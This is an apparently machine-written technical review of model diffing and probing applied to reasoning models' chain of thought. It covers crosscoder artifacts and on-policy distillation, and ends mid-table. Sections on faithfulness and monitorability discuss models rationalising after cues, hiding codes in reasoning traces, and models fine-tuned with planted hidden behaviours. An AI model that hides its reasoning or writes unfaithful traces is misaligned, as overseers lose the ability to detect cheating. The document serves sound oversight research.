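# Model diffing and probing applied to chain-of-thought reasoning in language models

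## Reasoning models, their written reasoning and their internal states

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is ordinary text, including trial calculations, checks and changes of plan, and one complete chain is called a reasoning trace. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and safety researchers would like to use it as one, for instance to catch a model that is planning to cheat on a task. But the model also computes with large arrays of numbers that users don't see, and the text may not match that computation.

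Model diffing and probing are two families of interpretability methods that examine a model's internal states. Model diffing compares two related models to find what training changed. Here the two are usually a reasoning model and its base model, the version before reasoning training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give the main argument for this approach in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*: fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so its effects should be limited in scope and easier to understand than a whole model. Probing studies a single model by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the model's internal states, such as whether the answer the model is about to give is correct.

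### Computing in activations and computing in text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and sends that vector up through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these adds its output to the vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, writes the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out normalisation, as

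$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. Because each component adds its output to this sum, a component in layer 30 can still use the output of one in layer 3. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about connections between distant layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention uses the current token and all earlier ones, while an MLP uses only the current token. Probes take as input the vector at one layer for one token, which is called an activation or hidden state.

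After the last layer, the model converts the activation of the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Within the stack, information moves up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. Attention therefore cannot carry a result that first appears at layer 50 to layer 10 of a later token. The result gets there only if the model writes it out, because written tokens re-enter at the bottom of the stack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point. The number of layers limits how long the series can be before this happens. Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, a reasoning model that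 many studies use, has 64 layers, according to its model card.

The number puzzle Countdown, which *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses as a test bed, illustrates this. In one puzzle, the player has to combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 by arithmetic to reach 32, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A model that writes "30 − 25 = 5" makes the 5 available to its first layer at every later token. It could instead keep the 5 in its activations, add 3 there, and write only the 8. Both are possible for a puzzle this small. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the need to think out loud, which arises when a task has too many steps for the model's stack of layers, from a propensity to do so, which a model could lose. Even on a hard task, some relevant reasoning may stay in the activations, and nothing in the architecture forces the written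 part to be legible. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be legible because models learn to use language much as people do.

### How developers make reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained in two ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) distillation, it learns to imitate reasoning traces written by another, usually stronger, model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used both, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes them in detail.

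Their model DeepSeek-R1-Zero came from RL training alone. For each question the model sampled 16 attempts. A rule-based check gave each attempt a reward $r_i$ for a correct answer, plus a reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers, and the training compared each attempt with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning said. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the count of reflective words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek also doubled the permitted length of an attempt, which may partly explain the spike.

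For distillation, Guo and colleagues collected about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning traces, and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them without RL. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for the same base model trained with RL. The full DeepSeek-R1 was trained with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand example traces, then RL, then more supervised fine-tuning, then RL again.

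When comparing reasoning models, it matters whether they were trained by RL or by distillation. RL can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time. Gandhi and colleagues gave two small base models identical RL training on Countdown, and Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy while Llama-3.2-3B stopped at about 30%. Before the training, the Qwen model already checked its work and changed course, while the Llama model mostly did not. When they first fine-tuned the Llama model on traces that showed these behaviours, it caught up, even if all the traces ended in wrong answers. Distillation trains a student model directly on the teacher's text, so the student could in principle learn to write "Wait" in the right places without acquiring whatever computation led the teacher to write it.

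A base model may already have been trained on reasoning traces. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web text used to train their base model contained a significant volume of them. As a control, they ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first commercial reasoning model. After RL, it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. So RL can produce the gain without that exposure, at least on a modest scale.

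Diffing and probing need access to the weights, and published work therefore leans on a handful of open pairs.

| Reasoning model | Model it started from | Route |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B | SFT distillation |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B | Qwen2.5-14B and 32B | SFT distillation |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | SFT distillation |
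| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | SFT distillation |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and 32B | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | RL training |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT and RL |

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of RL, because it started directly from the base models and gave a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 for anything else. Three of the 32-billion-parameter models in the table share one base, so a researcher can compare training methods from the same starting point. Only the Llama-70B pair starts from a model that had already been through instruction training.

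### The behaviours that studies label

Researchers have to label where a model backtracks before they can study what happens inside it at those points. Gandhi and colleagues defined four behaviours that many later studies adopted. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, kept the backtracking label and added several others. The most relevant here are uncertainty estimation and example testing. The examples below are invented, and all but the last use the Countdown puzzle above.

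| Behaviour | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result it already has | "5 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 is 32. Correct." |
| Backtracking | Abandons or revisits a line of reasoning | "30 + 3 is 33, but 25 and 4 can't make 1. Wait, try multiplying." |
| Subgoal setting | Names an intermediate target | "First I'll make 8." |
| Backward chaining | Works from the goal towards the inputs | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must give 8." |
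| Uncertainty estimation | States how sure it is | "I'm not certain this is the only way." |
| Example testing | Tries a case to test a hypothesis | "Is n² + n always even? For n = 3 it is 12." |

Papers draw the boundaries between the table's categories differently. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) defines backtracking as any return to an earlier stage, whether to correct a mistake or to explore another path. The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) count it only when the model explicitly abandons a failed line of reasoning and turns to an alternative, and they class the check that exposed the failure as verification. Two probes for "backtracking" may therefore have learned from different sets of sentences.

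In most of this work, another language model assigns the labels. Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o and found that distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the comparison models, and that larger shares of those sentences were backtracking, uncertainty estimation and example testing. However, the 8B, 14B and 32B models were compared with instruction-tuned siblings rather than the base models from which distillation started, so the difference is not purely an effect of reasoning training.

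Late in RL training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until one worked. A labeller relying on the text would record a drop in verification, but the text doesn't show whether the model had stopped checking or had moved the check into its activations.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

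A feature is a direction in activation space that is meant to stand for one concept or function. If a model has a feature for "this step contains a mistake", activations at faulty steps should lie further along that direction than activations at sound ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such directions without labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features $d_j$ and rewrites each activation $a$ as a sum of a few of them:

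$$a \approx b + \sum_j f_j(a)\, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } f_j(a) = 0.$$

At the word "Wait", the non-zero terms might be one feature for the start of a sentence and another for doubt about a calculation. Researchers name each feature by reading the passages where it is strong, so the names are interpretations. A crosscoder extends the idea to two or more models with one shared dictionary, and a transcoder approximates what an MLP layer computes.

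Probes start from labels. The most common kind is a logistic probe, which computes

$$p(y=1 \mid a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a + b)}}.$$

$y$ is the fact of interest, and training finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that best predict it on labelled examples. For a two-number activation $a = (1.5, 1)$, with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the score is 2 and the probability is about 0.88. Attention probes also learn how much weight to give each token. Researchers usually test probes on examples not used in training and report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

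A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract averages. With $D_+$ a set of examples that show a behaviour and $D_-$ a comparison set, the difference-of-means direction is

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p\in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p\in D_-} a(p).$$

If activations average (3, 1) where the model backtracks and (1, 1) overall, the difference is $u = (2, 0)$. Adding $u$ to the activations while the model writes is called steering, and $u$ is called a steering vector. Venhoff and colleagues found that distilled models changed approach more often when their backtracking vector was added and less often when it was subtracted.

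Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose one prompt contains 30 − 25 and a second contains 30 − 28. If copying the activation at a certain layer and token from the second run into the first changes the output from 5 to 2, that activation carries information on which the answer depends. The size of the effect is the change in some measure $L$ of the output:

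$$\Delta L = L(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - L(x).$$

Patching every layer and token in a long trace takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates $\Delta L$ from gradients instead.

### Present, used and disclosed

Suppose a multiple-choice prompt mentions that a professor favours answer B, and the model answers B. Whether the activations contain information about the remark, whether the model used it in choosing B, and whether the chain of thought discloses it are separate questions. A probe would almost certainly detect the remark, since it is in the prompt, but that tells us very little about why the model chose B. Finding out requires an intervention, such as patching in activations from a run without the remark and seeing whether the answer changes. Reading the chain of thought shows whether the model disclosed the remark, but the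 model may rely on the remark and write only about the merits of B, or mention it when it would have answered B anyway.

With reasoning models, it is especially easy to mistake information that is present in the internal states for information the model uses, because the reasoning trace becomes part of the model's input. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a probe that recovers the content of a reasoning step may be picking up what the model has just read rather than the computation behind its answer. Failed interventions also need careful interpretation, because the computation behind a behaviour may be spread over many directions or sites even if no single one controls it.

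Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. For a single step, Li and colleagues require that the activations encode the step's content and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. This tests only what the trace states, so a trace could pass at every step and still omit an influence such as the professor's remark. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three sources of low faithfulness, each with its own kind of test. The model may reach an answer first and rationalise it afterwards, which researchers test by planting such cues. The text may help the model compute without showing how it computes, which they test by altering or removing parts of the trace. The text may also contain a hidden code, which they test for by paraphrasing the trace, since a paraphrase should destroy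 the code.

Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of the written reasoning can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, so it depends on the reader. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable by a given class of monitors when a monitor in that class beats a baseline on cases it has not seen. A monitor that cannot follow the code cannot use even a perfectly faithful trace about a memory bug, while a very incomplete trace may still contain the one sentence that shows the model is cheating. To connect evidence from the written reasoning with evidence from the model's internal states, Korbak and colleagues suggest checking whether the tokens a monitor treats as important are also picked out by methods that look inside the model.

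## Comparing models through a shared dictionary of features

If a researcher trains one sparse autoencoder on a base model and another on the reasoning model made from it, feature 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other, and someone has to work out which features correspond. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) avoided this matching problem in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* with the crosscoder, which uses one dictionary for both models. Most feature-level comparisons of reasoning models use some version of it.

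### One encoding, two decoders

Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes the activation $a^B$ from the base model and $a^R$ from the reasoning model, usually from a middle layer, and computes one activation for each feature $j$:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_j^B\cdot a^B + w_j^R\cdot a^R + b_j\right).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Both models contribute to $f_j$, which is why researchers call this a joint encoding. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same list of feature activations, but with a separate direction per model:

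$$\hat a^{m} = b^{m} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{m}, \qquad m \in \{B, R\}.$$

Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\lVert a^m-\hat a^m\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^B\rVert+\lVert d_j^R\rVert\right).$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that keeps the number of active features small. It penalises each active feature in proportion to its activation and to the norms of its two decoder directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

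The comparison of the models comes from the decoder norms. If only the reasoning model needs a feature, the base decoder has no use for it, and training should shrink $d_j^B$ towards zero. A simple summary is the reasoning model's share of the total norm:

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^R\rVert}{\lVert d_j^B\rVert+\lVert d_j^R\rVert}.$$

A share near 0.5 marks a shared feature, a share near 1 a feature specific to the reasoning model, and a share near 0 one specific to the base model. For example, a feature with a norm of 0.2 in the base decoder and 0.8 in the reasoning decoder has a share of 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8. On a token where its activation is 2, it adds a vector of length 0.4 to the base model's reconstruction and one of length 1.6 to the reasoning model's, so it contributes much more to the reasoning model but isn't exclusive to it. Cut-offs don't carry over between papers that use different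 formulas. Minder and colleagues' formula gives the same feature ½(1 + (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8) = 0.875. That value is above their range for shared features (0.4 to 0.6) but below their cut-off for features specific to the fine-tuned model (0.9), so the feature would get neither label.

The penalty adds the norms of a feature's two directions separately, so a feature with norms 1 and 1 counts as 2. If the penalty instead treated both directions as one long vector, the same feature would count as √2, about 1.41, and shared features would be penalized less. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the separate sum encourages features to belong to one model, and that the single-vector version does not produce exclusive features. The loss for the first crosscoders therefore favored features specific to one model.

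### How shared features came to look new

Minder and colleagues showed that this push creates false discoveries. They trained a crosscoder with the original design on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Many of them made little sense on inspection. Two flaws in the loss explain the false discoveries.

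Complete Shrinkage occurs when the penalty erases a weak but real direction. For the feature in the example above, suppose the concept is present at strength 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the tuned one, the feature's activation is fixed at 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. For the base decoder, training picks the norm $d$ that minimises $(0.2-d)^2 + 0.4d$, which gives 0. For the tuned decoder, it minimises $(0.8-d)^2 + 0.4d$, which gives 0.6. The tuned model's share therefore rises from 0.8 to 1, so the feature looks new even though fine-tuning only strengthened it.

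In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder uses one set of features for the base model and another for the tuned model to describe a concept that both models have. The simplest case is two features that activate together, with norms (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their combined penalty equals that of a single shared feature with norms (1, 1), so the loss does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which one feature was labelled base-only and the other chat-only, though their directions were identical.

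To detect both problems they built a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple $\beta$ of that feature that best fits the activations of each model by least squares. The ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

should be near 0 for a feature that the base model lacks and near 1 for one that both models have equally. In the shrinkage example it comes out at 0.25, which gives the feature away, although its decoder norm in the base model is zero. Fitting the feature separately to what the crosscoder reconstructs and to what it fails to reconstruct tells the two flaws apart. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other features supply it. In the Gemma crosscoder, many chat-only features scored as high on the reconstruction test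 as ordinary shared features did.

Dropping the L1 penalty fixes this. A BatchTopK crosscoder instead enforces sparsity by keeping only the strongest feature activations, an average of $k$ per token over a batch of text, and setting the rest to zero. Training then no longer pushes small decoder norms to zero, and a pair of twins uses two of the limited number of activations where a shared feature uses one. When Minder and colleagues retrained with BatchTopK, the overlap with shared features disappeared.

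They also checked whether the labels identify features that affect behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the real chat model's next-token probabilities. With BatchTopK, the half of the candidate features with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the half with the least chat-specific norms did slightly better than the half with the most chat-specific norms. Decoder norms from an L1 crosscoder are therefore poor evidence that training added a feature, which affects most of the work on reasoning models described below.

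### The pull towards shared features

BatchTopK leaves a bias in the other direction. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error of both models, while a feature specific to one model reduces only that model's error. When the dictionary has too little room for every feature, a specific feature therefore has to fire more often to be included. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw this in Anthropic's models, where specific features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and many responded to unrelated contexts. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data, but only when the dictionary was too small for the number of true features, which is always the case with a real language model. To counter it, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared in advance and gave those a lower penalty, so that they would capture what the models have in common.

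*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post by the team behind the Gemma study, measures how much of the difference between the two models crosscoders miss. The crosscoder's reconstruction of this difference closed about 60% of the behavioural gap, but so did the part it failed to reconstruct. A sparse autoencoder trained on chat activations minus base activations closed 88%, while its error closed 30%. The authors conclude that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default tool for comparing models.

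Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, built that subtraction into the crosscoder. They were interested in narrow fine-tuning, which changes activations only slightly and on few inputs, so that a standard crosscoder spends its $k$ places on shared features and skips the change. Their version reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features, with a larger activation budget, and leaves 80% for the rest. It adds a loss term that asks the second group alone to predict the difference between the models:

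$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (a^{\text{tuned}}-a^{\text{base}}) - (D^{\text{tuned}}-D^{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\right\rVert^2,$$

where the matrices $D$ hold the decoder directions and $z_\Delta$ holds the activations of the non-shared features. They also let both models answer the same general prompts and ran each answer through both models, which supplies text where the two behave differently.

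The tests used ten models with a known, planted change. One had learned a false fact about oven temperatures for cakes, and another had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. In all ten, Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that fitted the planted change and altered behaviour when the researchers steered with it, though the effect was weak for a model with a hidden preference for cats. The designated-shared design succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on fewer. To check whether Delta-Crosscoder reports differences that don't exist, Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 on the norm scale. None of the ten models was a reasoning model, but the comparison suggests that a standard crosscoder that finds no new features may have missed them.

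### Reasoning features in distilled models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, were early to apply crosscoders to reasoning. They studied the DeepSeek distillations of Qwen at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, half from DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces and half from general text. Most features had a share near 0.5, and few were far from it in either direction. The features most specific to the distilled 1.5B model included one that fires at expressions of self-doubt in the reasoning, often just before "Wait", and one that fires where the model checks a result.

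The average share was highest for the 14B model, which the paper interprets as a hint that larger distilled models develop more features of their own. But the 14B model was also the only one of the three that started from a general base model rather than a mathematics one, so it may have had more to learn from distillation.

To test whether the features matter, Baek and Tegmark collected places where the text contains a marker word: "Wait" for self-reflection, "Therefore" or "Thus" for deduction, "Alternatively" for a new approach, and "But" or "However" for contrast. They switched off the features that fired often at those words and had a share above 0.5, then measured the change in the model's score for the word. The score fell sharply in the distilled model for all four categories and hardly changed in the base model. Part of this difference comes from how the features were selected, because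 a feature with a share above 0.5 has a longer direction in the distilled model, so switching it off removes more from that model. The fall in the distilled model is more informative than the difference between the models, because it shows that the features help to produce the words.

Steering had more striking effects. Adding one feature's direction made the distilled model reason at great length about "What is 5-1?" and check its answer several times. Adding a feature associated with deduction had the opposite effect. Given the sequence 16, 32, 48, the model no longer expressed doubts about multiplication and went almost straight to 64.

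It is much less certain that distillation created these features. The crosscoder used the L1 penalty, and the features most specific to the base model also sometimes fired in reasoning contexts, as would happen if Latent Decoupling had split one shared concept into two. Baek and Tegmark argue instead that the base model's versions represent only the word "wait", because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself, which it rarely does anyway. This argument is reasonable, but a feature can exist in the base model and have little effect because later layers don't yet act on it. Latent Scaling could help settle the question.

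Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked at the moment just before the word appears. Their crosscoder compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model at layer 15. Rather than read through 32,768 features, they scored each one by its contribution to the probability of writing "wait" next. The exact contribution is the drop in that probability when the feature's activation goes to zero. They estimated it for all features together with a form of attribution patching:

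$$\hat m_j = f_j \left(d_j^{R}\cdot\nabla_a M\right),$$

where $M$ is the total probability of all spellings of "wait". They averaged the scores over 620 traces, each cut off just before its first "wait", and kept the 50 features that promote the word most and the 50 that suppress it most.

The promoters mostly fired on "wait" and "But". The suppressors were more varied. One fired on the full stop at the end of a line of reasoning, and another on the final answer to a mathematics problem. In steering tests on a single prompt, which asked for three primes that add up to 100, several features changed what the model did next, making it return to its initial approach, repeat that it didn't know, recall irrelevant facts, or wrap up and answer. Steering strongly with the promoters often produced only "WaitWait…", and Troitskii and colleagues suspect that many of them only make the model output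 "wait".

They then steered four features, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems, 81 of which the unsteered model had solved. Three features left accuracy between 79% and 84%, and one cut it to 61%. All four lengthened the responses, by 21% to 45%. At least for these features, more visible reconsidering did not make the reasoning more effective.

The comparison with the base model adds little here. The score depends on the reasoning model's decoder and gradient, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on that model could have produced similar lists. The base model matters when Troitskii and colleagues sort the features into base, shared and reasoning-specific. They find more reasoning-specific features among the suppressors than among the promoters, which would mean that training taught the model when not to write "wait" as well as when to write it. But this sorting relies on L1 decoder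 norms, and they tell readers to treat it with caution.

### Which kind of training adds features

The distilled models above can't show whether RL would have had the same effect, because they differ from RL-trained models in data as well as method. For *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one copy of each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, with RL and another with SFT distillation, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT models learned from correct solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B. Both kinds of model improved at mathematics, but their results on other tasks differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after SFT.

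Separate crosscoders compared each trained model with its base. For SFT, a substantial number of features had a share above 0.8, some of them close to 1. Others had a share close to 0, so the model may have stopped using them. For RL, very few features had a share near either extreme. The results were similar for a crosscoder trained on all three models together and for a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the three-model version, each model's share is its decoder norm divided by the sum of all three, so a feature with norms 0.2 (base), 0.8 (SFT) and 0.2 (RL) has an SFT share of 0.67.

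The loss is again the L1 version, so the number of features that SFT "added" is probably too high. The difference between the two kinds of training is harder to dismiss, since the same flaw applied to both. However, Complete Shrinkage occurs when a concept is much stronger in one model than in the other, and SFT may have produced more such imbalances without creating any new features. Training a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same models would help to show whether SFT added features or only changed the strength of existing ones.

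Shi and colleagues also compared checkpoints during training. The 50 features most specific to the SFT model stayed largely the same from early on, while the RL model's top 50 kept changing until near the end. They interpret this as RL exploring candidate features before it settles. But the RL list could also change by chance if almost every feature in the RL crosscoder has a share near 0.5, because small random differences would then decide which ones reach the top 50. Shi and colleagues also trained a new crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note that independently trained crosscoders may learn entirely different features.

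The study also claims that a small set of features carries RL's benefits over to tasks outside mathematics. For five question-answering tests, Shi and colleagues collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model at the last token. Fifty features met their threshold on all five tests in the 4B model, and 16 did in the 7B model. Setting these features to zero made the RL models answer between 14% and 46% of the collected questions incorrectly. Fixing them at a high value made the base models answer between 12.5% and 56% correctly.

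The base model scores zero on these questions, which were selected because it fails them, so any disturbance that changes its answers can only raise its score. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, a model that picked again at random would get about a quarter right. The boosted base models got 36.3% and 12.5%. The results tables don't include a baseline with randomly chosen features, which would have shown how much of the effect is specific to this set. The evidence that RL adds few features is stronger than the evidence that these particular features explain the breadth of RL's effects. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) claims to trace tool use to just one feature.

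### When a model uses the features it already has

If RL adds few features, its effect must lie mostly elsewhere, and decoder norms are badly suited to finding it. They measure how strongly an active feature contributes to each model, but not when the feature is active. For example, if both models have the same direction for doubt about a calculation, but reasoning training makes the model activate it after every subtraction, the share stays at 0.5 and the crosscoder shows no difference. Minder and colleagues describe this as a significant limitation of their method. Decoder norms also can't show whether a feature affects behaviour, or how the model computes it, which transcoder adapters are meant to capture. And a list of differences doesn't establish that they are enough to turn the base model into the reasoning model, which is the aim of constructive model diffing.

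Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, found a way to measure changes in feature use. On-policy distillation combines the two training routes. The student writes its own attempts, as in RL, but the reward is replaced by a denser signal, a comparison of the student's next-token probabilities with a teacher model's at each position. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the student separately with three teachers. For each teacher, a BatchTopK crosscoder covered the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher.

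The obvious way to see which features each student uses is to look at the feature activations, but joint encoding produces one set of activations for all three models. Another option is to feed in one student through its own encoder and leave the other student's input empty, much as Shi and colleagues did when they scored features for the base and RL models separately. Yu and colleagues show why this goes wrong when two models are very similar. Write $W_B$ and $W_O$ for the encoders of the student before and after training, and $h_B$ and $h_O$ for its activations. Their joint contribution can be rearranged exactly as

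$$W_B h_B + W_O h_O = (W_B+W_O)\,\frac{h_B+h_O}{2} + \frac{W_B-W_O}{2}\,(h_B-h_O).$$

The two students' activations differ by only 7% to 12% of their length, so the last term is tiny. Crosscoder training therefore determines the sum $W_B + W_O$ well but barely changes the difference $W_B - W_O$, which stays close to its random starting values.

For example, suppose the activation is a single number, 1.0 before the model is trained and 1.1 after. One crosscoder might have encoder weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.1 and 0.9. Their joint outputs are 1.01 and 1.09, which are so close that crosscoder training barely distinguishes the two. But taken separately, the first crosscoder's encoders give 0.9 before and 0.11 after, as if the feature had nearly disappeared. The second's give 0.1 and 0.99, as if the feature had newly appeared.

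The swap readout puts the same student's activation into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's input fixed:

$$z_s = \mathrm{enc}(h_s, h_s, h_T).$$

Both crosscoders in the example now correctly give 1.0 before training and 1.1 after it. In general, the badly determined difference cancels, and the change in a feature's input between two checkpoints is $(W_B+W_O)(h_{s'}-h_s)$, with no contribution from the teacher. The readout also rescales each checkpoint's activations to a common average length, so that an overall increase in their size doesn't push features over their firing threshold. On the real crosscoders, the separate-encoder method agreed with the swap readout on only about a third of active features.

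The teachers differed from the student in size, RL training, or both. Accuracy is the average over three sets of competition mathematics problems, on which the student scored 41.6% before training.

| Teacher | Difference from the student | Student's accuracy after training | Share of the teacher's lead recovered | Frequently used features whose firing rate changed by less than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
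| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | Same model after further RL | 56.6% | 80% | 98.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Larger, with further RL | 49.4% | 26% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Larger | 43.5% | 9% | 99.4% |

The trained student had no feature that belonged mainly to it in any of the three settings. No feature that fired at least ten times before training stopped firing afterwards, and no feature that had never fired before training started firing. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features of their own, such as those for titles of works, religious texts and mathematical notation, and the student acquired none of them. The JustRL teacher, which is the student trained with RL, had no features of its own either. These results agree with what Shi and colleagues found for RL, and they come from a crosscoder without the L1 flaw.

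Firing rates can stay this stable despite a 15-point gain in accuracy because each rate is an average over about three million tokens, and a feature can keep its rate while firing on different tokens. With the JustRL teacher, about 12% of the features active on a typical token changed.

The largest changes in rate involved words that signal the next step in a reasoning trace. With the JustRL teacher, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often after training, close to the 34% drop in the teacher itself. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often. Features for such words make up 0.4% of the dictionary but 12% of the 50 features that changed most with this teacher. That share was 4% with the Skywork teacher and zero with the third teacher, which hardly changed the student. Yu and colleagues measured these rates on fixed text that none of the models wrote during the test, so the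 drop for "Wait" comes from the student responding differently to the same words, not from writing "Wait" less often. The feature names are only rough guides, since one of two features labelled "So / Therefore" fired 35% less often and the other 34% more.

The claim that no new features appeared is less certain than it looks from the table. These crosscoders explain about 81% of the variance in the student's activations, so a new feature could be in the unexplained part. Yu and colleagues note that the readout reconstructs the student about equally well before and after training, but this test isn't very sensitive. The change is 7% to 12% of the activations' length, or roughly 0.5% to 1.4% of their squared length, so even if the dictionary missed all of it, explained variance would fall by only about a percentage point. Their crosscoders are also biased towards shared features, which Delta-Crosscoder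 was built to counter.

Yu and colleagues ran a causal test on another pair, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and an RL-trained Qwen3 4B model as the teacher. Developers often precede on-policy distillation with a short SFT warm-up on the teacher's solutions, and in this test a warm-up on 704 solutions raised the student's final accuracy from 17.6% to 22.0%. The crosscoders detected no new features from the warm-up, but the student's use of existing features shifted, partly in the same direction as in the later distillation and partly in other directions. Features for "Wait" and "Alternatively" activated less often, and a feature for laying out a plan activated more often.

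They then imposed this shift on a student that had been distilled without the warm-up, leaving its weights unchanged. At every token, they ran the original student and the warmed-up student on the text so far and took the difference between their feature activations under the swap readout. They used the decoder to convert this difference back into a vector, which they added to the distilled student's residual stream at a middle layer. They also subtracted the vector from the student that had received both warm-up and distillation. As a control, they shuffled the difference across features so that the changes applied to the wrong directions.

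| Student | Unmodified | With the warm-up's feature change | With the shuffled change |
|---|---|---|---|
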